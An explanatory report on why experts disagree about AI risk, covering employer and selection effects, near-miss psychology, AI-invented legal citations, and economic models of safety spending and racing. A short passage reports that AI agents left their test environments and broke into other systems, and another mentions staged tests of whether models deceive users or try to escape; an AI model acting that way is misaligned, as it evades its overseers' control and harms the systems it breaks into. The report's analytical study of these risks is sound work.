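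In interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, those from the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the interviews, which included seven current and four former employees of the companies building the most capable AI. Twenty of the 25 named this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. It might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster.

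The participants had their own explanations for the divide. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, and that working at the companies had shown them how fast AI was improving and how often predicted limits had failed to appear. One of them thought academics who raised the idea risked losing funding. A PhD student said academics might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that firm believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors.

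If these accounts are right, incentives at AI companies run in the opposite direction from those in toxicology. A prediction that AI may soon become uncontrollably powerful alarms safety researchers, but it may also attract investors, because a system that could automate research would be extremely valuable. Chemical companies have no such reason to advertise the dangers of their products. So an AI company's staff won't necessarily play down every risk. They have more reason to play down risks that would embarrass the company, such as careless handling of data, than risks that imply its technology is important.

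The interviews are good evidence of what researchers say about their workplaces, but not of how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal recommendations or contacts from a program that trains AI alignment researchers. Field alone sorted the answers into themes. One professor said that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and don't think much about intelligence explosions, so the culture inside Silicon Valley companies may not be typical of AI companies elsewhere.

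The much larger AI Impacts survey (Grace et al.) found the same median probability of extinction, 5%, among researchers in academia and industry. Industry researchers gave slightly more probability to an extremely good long-run future, 12.75% against 10%. Equal medians don't rule out a modest difference, though. The survey also counted any company as industry, which could mean a bank or a start-up, while the interviews covered only five frontier companies.

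Still, an employer effect as large as the one among American toxicologists should have shown up in so large a survey. Where people work seems to correlate more with their trust in companies, and perhaps with how fast they expect AI to improve, than with how likely they think a catastrophe is. Working at a frontier company doesn't prevent people from raising the alarm, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show.

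### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test would follow the same people before and after they take a job. About 400 of the experts Pew surveyed in 2024 were students, and Pew could ask them the same questions again after they find work. If the differences come from selection, the students who later joined companies would already have trusted companies more in 2024. If they come from employers' influence, the students' views would have been similar in 2024 and diverged later. Some students may adjust their views early, while hoping for an offer, so an earlier first survey would be better.

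Former employees offer a second test, since an influence that depends on pay should fade once the pay stops. Field and colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, who had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was. Four people are too few to settle much, and some people leave because they already disagree with their employer.

Changes of employer or funder that people didn't choose would be better evidence, for the reason Kahan gave when proposing random assignment. A large company might buy a small one whose staff had never applied to work there, or a research funder might pick at random among equally good applicants. If the staff's or grantees' opinions then moved toward those of the new employer or funder, selection could not be the reason.

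Differences in who works for each type of employer are the easiest to check. Researchers would compare women with women, biologists with biologists, and people with similar politics across employers, and see how much of the gap remained. The Pew data probably already allow a comparison of men at companies with men at universities. Barke and Jenkins-Smith made a similar comparison by scientific field and still found a difference between employers.

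Showing academics the unreleased systems that company researchers have seen could help separate the influence of experience from that of pay. If company researchers expect fast progress because of what they have seen, the academics should move toward their view. Access should change little if the company researchers' views come from pay or loyalty instead.

### Safety researchers have an interest too

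The same questions apply to AI safety researchers. Their jobs, grants and professional standing depend on others believing the risk is real, and a safety researcher who decided it was negligible would have little reason to stay in the field. Critics make a similar complaint about funders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' work on AI safety, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they think it crowds out other issues.

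Pay is probably a weak influence on safety researchers, many of whom could probably earn at least as much by building AI. Reputation, friendships and years of commitment may matter more. Selection is almost certainly strong, because worry about AI is a common reason for entering AI safety. Selection would help explain why safety researchers in Field's survey were much less likely than academics or industry staff to think the risks overstated. It could also help explain why, in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

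Agreement among safety researchers who chose the field because they already worried about AI risk is weaker evidence of that risk than agreement among the same number of people who hadn't chosen the field for that reason. This doesn't make the researchers wrong, just as people who became doctors because they cared about disease are not mistaken about disease. Academics are not a neutral baseline either, if those who talk about intelligence explosions risk their funding or reputation.

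The toxicologists suggest that it is more useful to ask whether an expert's trust in a method depends on its results than to ask who pays whom. Researchers could describe a test for dangerous behavior in an AI model, such as deceiving its users, and ask company staff and safety researchers how reliable it is. They would then tell half the participants that the model had passed and half that it had failed, and ask again. If company staff trusted the test less after hearing that the model failed, and safety researchers trusted it less after hearing that it passed, both groups would have an affiliation bias.

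There is a little evidence that safety researchers do respond to reassuring news. Some concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates after seeing how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4. But they had changed their view of other people's behavior, which didn't require them to doubt their own theory.

Safety researchers at AI companies have an incentive to believe both that AI is dangerous, because that is the premise of their field, and that their own employer is handling the danger well. Both beliefs may be true, but a survey that asks only about the danger would miss the second. Asking safety staff at companies, universities and nonprofits to rate both the risk and the precautions of named companies, including their own, would show whether the gap in trust that Pew found also exists among safety researchers.

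## What does experience of past failures do to a profession's judgment?

Company researchers told Field and colleagues that working on new AI models had taught them how fast AI improves. Doctors, pilots, lawyers and security staff also learn from their work, including its failures. They can overestimate or underestimate a danger, depending largely on whether they remember a disaster or a long period without one.

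### Vivid failures and quiet years

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. People also remember plane crashes easily, and so overestimate how often planes crash. Each profession has failures that its members remember easily, and a surgeon who has lost a patient to a rare complication will probably watch for it for years.

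Most of the time, though, nothing goes wrong, which has the opposite effect. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues) opens with doctors and parents who disagree about a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up the side effects read that about 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure. Doctors know this figure too, but they have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. At that rate, a doctor who vaccinates 1,000 children has a 93% chance of seeing no seizures.

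To test whether this matters, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students gambles for points worth two cents each. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real. In each group, 25 students faced each gamble.

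| Choice | Took the second option after reading the odds | Took the second option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| A 25% chance of winning 3, or a 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The first row is the closest to a safety decision. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss, but twice as many students took it after sampling. In every row, students who had sampled acted as if the rare outcome, good or bad, was less likely than it was.

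One reason is that the students stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks. On average, 78% of them met the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the first gamble, all 12 students who had seen fewer big losses than the odds implied took the risk, compared with six of the other 13. Recent clicks also counted for more. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half 59%. This would make old disasters count for less even for someone with plenty of experience.

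If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% event and 50 trials, that is 0.99⁵⁰, so about 61% of people would never see it. Another 31% would see it once and might put its probability at 2%, and the remaining 9% would see it at least twice and overestimate it even more. Together, 100 such people would see about 50 events in 5,000 trials, so they could estimate the probability accurately if they pooled their experience. If they don't, most of them will think the event doesn't happen.

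Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect is just this arithmetic. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's view that the students' samples misled them and their reasoning was otherwise normal, but argue that people underweight rare events more than the samples alone explain. If small samples are the whole problem, sharing records should fix it, but if people also discount rare events they know about, a profession needs rules that work even when its members aren't worried.

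### What people learn from a near miss

A near miss reveals a danger without the damage, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that people often learn the wrong lesson from one because they count it as a success. They had students and NASA staff rate a project manager whose decisions led to a space mission that succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. The lucky manager got ratings similar to the successful one's, and both were rated much higher than the one who failed.

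In a second set of studies, participants had to make a risky decision themselves. Everyone read the same data on how often equipment failed, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and more often chose the riskier option.

Feeling a little safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a good one, which fails disastrously in 10% of storms, or a bad one, which fails in 40%. Its risk of failing in a storm is 25%. If you learn only that it survived one storm, it is somewhat more likely to be a good one, and the risk falls to 22%. But suppose you also learn that it survived with damage, which happens in 10% of storms for good machines and 30% for bad ones. Then it is probably a bad one, and the risk rises to about 33%. An engineer who notes the survival and overlooks the damage will think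 the risk has fallen when it has risen. NASA had found seal damage on earlier flights before a seal failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Professions can teach their members to see near misses the second way, and some have tried harder than others.

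### Aviation

International rules for commercial aviation define the purpose of an accident investigation as preventing future accidents, not assigning blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and whose rules may have contributed to a crash.

A crash taught people in American aviation the value of sharing near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely cleared the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but TWA's never heard about it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs and the FAA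 pays for. NASA can't punish them, and it removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

This deals with the problem of small samples, because thousands of people learn from an experience that one crew had and they probably never would have. The FAA also began requiring large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground, and it still works long after the pilots who remember 1974 retired.

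Pilots also have a stronger motive than most professionals to avoid accidents, since they are on the plane. But this can't be the full explanation, because the TWA crew had that motive and still lacked the other crew's information.

### Medicine

Hospitals have borrowed part of this system, and staff file reports when something harms a patient or nearly does. But in 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that staff reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, partly because they often didn't realize the events should be reported.

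ECRI, an independent American patient safety organization, publishes a yearly list of the ten worst technology hazards in health care, based on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests (*Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*). AI chatbots came first in the 2026 list because they give answers that sound expert, although they are not regulated as medical devices (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). AI also came first in 2025, but that entry was about AI built into health technology, which can treat some groups of patients worse if its training data are biased (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*).

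Safety specialists compile the list, so it doesn't show how worried ordinary doctors are. It also doesn't show that warnings work. In *Déjà Vu in Healthcare Tech Hazards*, ECRI's chief executive, Schabacker, pointed out that AI had made the list in four of the previous five years and cybersecurity in eight years running, and asked why hospitals hadn't fixed problems they knew about. For AI, part of the answer may be that the hazard keeps changing under the same name. A hospital that spent 2025 checking its scanning software for bias would have done little about the risk to patients who ask a chatbot about their chest pain.

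Medical staff may also be unable to tell whether a device uses AI, a difficulty that aviation mostly avoids. ECRI's *AI Resources* offers staff a guide to reporting problems with AI devices, which covers how to identify them. A nurse who can't tell will report an AI error as an ordinary equipment fault or a colleague's mistake. AI could then regularly cause errors in a hospital without anyone there gaining experience of AI errors.

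### Lawyers and invented cases

In June 2023 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The story was reported around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. By then there were 116 known cases of the mistake in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

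The count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, of decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had invented, usually citations. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) found 2,203 on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most involved people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported in November that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

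Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries that involved a lawyer. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

These figures don't give the rate at which lawyers make the mistake. The count depends on how many filings lawyers draft with AI, how many of those contain unchecked errors, and how often a judge or opponent notices. All three may have changed. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have also learned what to look for. Individual lawyers may have become more careful even as the total rose. But AI use would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year to explain the jump from 14 to 207 by itself.

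A famous failure still achieved strikingly little. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem continued despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Scott Schlegel blamed lawyers who still don't understand the technology's limits, and Charlotin's data also point to time pressure.

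The experiments on sampling suggest another reason. Lawyers read about other people's sanctions, but they see their own briefs go through. If an unchecked brief had a 1% chance of causing trouble, 61% of lawyers who filed 50 of them would never have a problem. Lawyers who test the tools themselves can be misled in the same way. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, depending on the tool. A lawyer who tried five queries would see no errors 39% of the time with the most accurate tool and 14% of the time with the least accurate.

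### How the courts responded

Judges at first relied on existing rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making everyone who filed a document certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many argued that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The court dropped the idea and posted a reminder on its website.

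In February 2026 the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and that ignorance was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been. The lawyer had made things worse by blaming publicly available versions of the cases before admitting to using AI.

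Penalties have since become harsher in some courts. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay the opposing side nearly $39,000. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, report that courts imposed harsher penalties because lighter measures hadn't deterred people, but they call sanctions reactive and uneven.

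The typical penalty remains small. Among American entries that involved a lawyer and recorded a sum, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. If courts caught one unchecked brief in 100, a $3,000 fine would average $30 per unchecked brief, much less than the price of an hour's checking. A suspension or a ruined reputation would do far more harm, but a lawyer who has never met anyone suspended may give that risk little weight.

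Rule makers are now moving toward checks before filing. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations aren't fabricated. That assurance still depends on the lawyer's care. Courts could copy aviation's ground warning more closely by running every filing through a citation checker when it arrives. Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, has offered software since 2024 that compares a document's citations with more than 18 million on record.

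### Did AI incidents change security staff's minds?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. There is no good evidence that these disclosures changed the views of security staff, who might seem the most likely to learn from AI incidents because studying break-ins is part of their job. Nobody appears to have asked the same group of security staff about AI before and after the disclosures.

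The September 2026 survey that Markovic reported gives only a hint of how past failures affect judgment. Most of the participants had encountered AI-written phishing, but only a minority named it as a main worry. If experience of an attack simply raised concern about it, you would expect the opposite. Each phishing email that a filter stops is a small near miss, but security staff may count it as a success for the filter, and they may be right if the filters are good enough.

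AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing development since 2023, but many things besides incidents could explain that. A better test would be whether the skeptics from the 2023 adversarial collaboration have changed their minds. They said that loss of control would worry them, and the disclosures of 2026 are much closer to that than a high score on a mathematics test is.

Even so, the disclosures could widen the gap between professions. An agent that leaves its test environment without causing a catastrophe is a near miss, and Tinsley and colleagues' work suggests that some people will be reassured because nothing terrible followed. A safety researcher who has long expected agents to escape will more easily see a disaster that almost happened.

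### Harms that have not happened

A clean record is informative only if it is long. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a year of 30 million flights without a certain kind of accident would be strong evidence that its probability is below about 1 in 10 million per flight. (For a large number of trials, the usual statistical test at the 95% level rules out any probability above roughly three divided by that number.) If capable AI agents had been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, the same test would rule out only an annual risk above 63%, so it would not exclude an estimate of 0.1% or one of 25%.

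The skeptics' longer record, humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have been around the whole time, but it includes almost no years with capable AI. Nobody can have experience of a past human extinction, because no one would be left to learn from it.

Experience can also lead people to look for danger in the wrong place. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing 150 people. The door was a sensible response to the earlier failure, but it was based on the assumption that the danger would come from the cabin.

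Something similar is happening in law. After the first scandal, lawyers and judges learned to look for cases that don't exist, which a lookup tool can find in seconds. But 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support, and Elrod observed that false quotations from real cases are now common. Someone has to read the case to catch these errors. Hicks describes even subtler errors in tests of AI-written briefs, where the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Courts don't sanction lawyers for weak arguments, so a lawyer could lose cases this way for years without learning that AI was the cause.

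One partial remedy is to create experience before the harm occurs. Airline pilots practice engine failures in simulators, although many will never have one in the air. AI developers similarly put models in staged situations to see whether they deceive users or try to escape. These exercises give people examples to remember, which should help prevent complacency after years without failures. But designers can only stage failures they think of, and they learned what to fear from the failures they already know.

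## How much safety spending does a given estimate of risk justify?

People who judge a danger differently will usually want different budgets for preventing it. To compare those budgets, you need a rule for turning an estimate of risk into a sum of money. Security economists have used one since 2002, when two professors at the University of Maryland asked how much a company should spend to protect information such as a customer list.

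### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start with L, the money a company would lose in a breach, and v, the probability of a breach if it spends nothing extra. Spending an amount z lowers the probability from v to some smaller number S, so the expected loss falls from vL to SL. The company gains the difference and pays the cost:

net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

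The company should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. Each dollar achieves less than the one before, so the company should eventually stop.

Finding that point requires a formula for S. Suppose that L is $100 million and that S = v/(1 + z/$1M). The first million dollars then halves the probability, the second brings it down to a third of where it started, and the third to a quarter. In millions of dollars, the net benefit is 100v − 100v/(1 + z) − z. It stops rising when 100v/(1 + z)² = 1, which gives:

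best spending = $1M × (√(100v) − 1)

If the answer is negative, the company should spend nothing.

| Probability of a breach (v) | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Probability left after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20M | $3.47M | 4.5% |
| 5% | $5M | $1.24M | 2.2% |
| 1% | $1M | $0 | 1% |

At 1%, the first dollar saves only a dollar and each later one saves less, so two managers who put the probability at 5% and 1% would disagree about whether to spend anything. The justified budget grows proportionally faster than the probability just above 1%, but more slowly above 4%. For example, 20% is four times 5% but justifies only 2.8 times the spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) calculates that a company facing a 20% risk and buying protection in whole millions should spend $4 million, because the fourth million saves exactly what it costs.

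### When other people bear the loss

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. Suppose a breach still does $100 million of damage, but the company pays only a tenth of it and its customers pay the rest. For the company, L is now $10 million. With v at 20%, it does best to spend $1M × (√2 − 1), or $0.41 million, and the probability of a breach falls only to 14%. Breaches and their prevention now cost the company and its customers a combined $14.6 million on average, compared with $7.9 million if the company bore the whole loss.

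A company that bore the whole loss but put the probability at 2% would also spend $0.41 million. In this form of the model, only the product of v and L matters, so a lower probability estimate and a smaller share of the loss have the same effect on the budget. An outsider therefore can't tell from a small safety budget whether the company doubts the danger or expects others to bear the loss.

Correcting a company's risk estimate and increasing its liability are different remedies, though, and either can achieve little on its own. For example, a company that bears a tenth of the loss and estimates a 20% risk at 2% spends nothing. Convincing it that the risk is 20% raises its spending to $0.41 million, and so does making it liable for the whole loss without changing its estimate. Doing both raises its spending to $3.47 million.

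AI probably has large externalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of people who appear in AI-generated sexual images without their consent. The Delphi panel saw a similar mismatch between who is responsible and who gets hurt. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster cost $1 trillion and the company responsible was worth $50 billion, the company would bear at most a twentieth of the loss, even if the courts worked perfectly.

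In some forms of the model, disbelief and externalities affect spending differently. Gordon and Loeb also consider a formula in which very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if the probability of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. If it mistook a 90% risk for 35%, it would spend about $37,000 when it should have spent nothing. Underestimating the risk can therefore raise the budget, whereas bearing less of the loss never does. A similar upper cutoff may be why some people who think an AI catastrophe is almost certain would rather stop development than pay for more safety research.

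### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The formula in the worked example is a special case in which the best spending never exceeds 25%. The company reaches that limit when v is 4% and it spends $1 million against an expected loss of $4 million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents. It recommends that a company add up the expected harm from its agents' actions and spend no more than a third of that amount on controlling them. It calls spending more than that over-insuring.

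That advice is safe only where the model's assumptions hold. The model assumes that the company is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome, not how bad the worst could be), decides once, already has basic security in place, and can buy protection in small amounts. If instead the only available fix costs $19 million and removes an expected loss of $20 million, the company should buy it, even though the fix costs 95% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that other researchers have extended the rule to many more formulas and found some for which it fails.

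Gordon and Loeb also left out catastrophic losses, because their assumption of risk-neutrality becomes unrealistic when a loss is enormous. They expected a more cautious decision-maker to spend more. So the 37% rule is a poor guide to spending on existential risk.

Even for ordinary losses, the rule's spending cap depends on whose losses the company counts. The company that bears a tenth of a $100 million loss has an expected loss of $2 million, so the rule caps its budget at $0.74 million, but the best spending for everyone affected was $3.47 million.

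### Jones on what society should spend

A calculation for society as a whole has no externality, at least within one country. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made one for the United States. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines one typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and people who survive it enjoy the rest of their lives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

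s/(1 − s) = η × δ × W

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the extinction risk, and W is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, so W is about 180. Jones suggests 1% for δ and at least 0.01 for η. Taking η as 0.01 justifies spending 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

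The fuller version of the model has a formula for how risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows how the best level of spending changes if we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
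| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future generations count, as many people as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget falls both when spending works badly, because the money achieves little, and when it works very well, because less is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

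These percentages look too high by the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person. It would cut each person's chance of dying by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to come from W, in which Jones compares the value of life with one year of consumption. The model spreads the spending over ten years, so the comparison should be with ten years of consumption, and W is ten times too large. With that corrected, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. At a risk of 5%, the median answer among AI researchers, the best budget would be about 8% of GDP.

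Jones's broader argument still holds, but it depends more on the risk estimate and on whether spending works than it appears from the table. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that costs about $8,600 per person, so it pays for itself if it cuts each person's chance of dying by 0.086 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, removing a fiftieth of it would be more than enough. At 1%, the spending would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk, and at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, nearly a quarter.

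Jones's formula also assumes that early spending achieves little, since it takes a year of GDP to remove half of the removable risk. If the first few billion dollars pay for research nobody has tried, they may reduce the risk far more than the formula assumes, and a modest budget would then be worthwhile even at low estimates of the risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a large figure in a different way. They calculate that, even at the low estimates of risk they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it entirely. A real program would offer less than complete safety, so it would justify less spending.

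### Why rivals who agree on the risk still underspend

Even a company that accepts a high estimate of the risk and would bear all of the loss may spend too little on safety if it is racing a competitor. Money and computing power spent on safety can't be used to improve the product, and time spent testing gives the competitor a chance to catch up.

In the worked example, suppose that every dollar the company spends on safety also costs it a dollar of expected profit, because a rival gets ahead. This doubles the cost of safety, and at v = 20% the company's best level of spending falls from $3.47 million to $2.16 million. If the company also bears only a tenth of the loss, it spends nothing. The rival gains the profit that the company loses, so the second dollar isn't a cost to society.

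In a race to build powerful AI, the effect could be much larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes earlier. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the pace that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

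Gan separates two causes, each of which makes the other worse. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which is an externality, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, and to 33% if each company counted all of the danger it added but still competed for the prize.

These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would put half of their computing power into research. So the model can't show that real companies race this hard, but it does show that companies can agree completely about a danger and still choose to race. It also suggests that a bigger safety budget can partly undo its own benefit. When Gan required every company to raise safety research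 from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies put all the rest into making their models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race to build AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. In the paper's model, adding more companies makes each of them shift resources from safety to speed.

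Competition can increase safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several businesses that use the same supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency that makes its chatbot safer cuts its own costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit its safety work brings to the agencies.

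Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Its result differs from Gan's because an agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and gains customers by avoiding them, while an extinction would affect every company, so none could gain customers by having been safer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push companies to deploy too early, because being first is an advantage, or too late, because each may wait for its rivals to discover the problems.

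### Can anyone budget on such uncertain numbers?

All these calculations need a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting numbers on speculation makes it look more solid than it is. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence, but argue that governments have to set priorities, as they already do by spending little on the threat of alien invasion.

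A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts can be used alongside scenario planning, and that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who forecasts AI progress accurately. These checks are less useful for extinction risk, because accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

A company doesn't need a precise probability to set a safety budget. If it thinks v is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, it should spend exactly what it would if it were sure of 20%, because its expected loss is the same. Mistakes in the estimate also cost less than you might expect. A company that budgets for 5% when v is actually 20% ends up $2.2 million worse off than it could have been, twice the $1.1 million it loses by budgeting for 20% when v is actually 5%. Spending nothing when v is 20% costs $12.1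 million.

The reply has limits. The average of several guesses is only as reliable as the guesses themselves, and if someone invents a 1% risk for every imaginable disaster, the safety budgets those risks justify will soon add up to more than the whole economy. The reply is also stronger for funding research than for restricting AI. If research money is wasted, only the money is lost, but a restriction could delay medical treatments or other benefits that aren't counted as costs in a safety budget.

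Uncertainty about whether spending works may matter more than uncertainty about the risk. If two economists both accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI, one could reasonably propose spending nothing and the other hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on how much of the risk they think money can remove. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces that risk, and researchers may never be able to measure it directly.

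Companies can estimate everyday harms better, because these accidents are common enough to count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a company needs records of what its AI agents did before it can estimate the harm they cause. Without those records, it can't tell whether it is spending too much or too little on controlling the agents.

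## How much is spent on AI safety, and does spending follow concern?

A company can use Gordon and Loeb's model to work out what it should spend on safety. It is harder to find out what companies and governments actually spend, because much of the money is spent inside private companies and people disagree about what counts as safety spending. The effect of that disagreement is easiest to see in research papers, because they are public.

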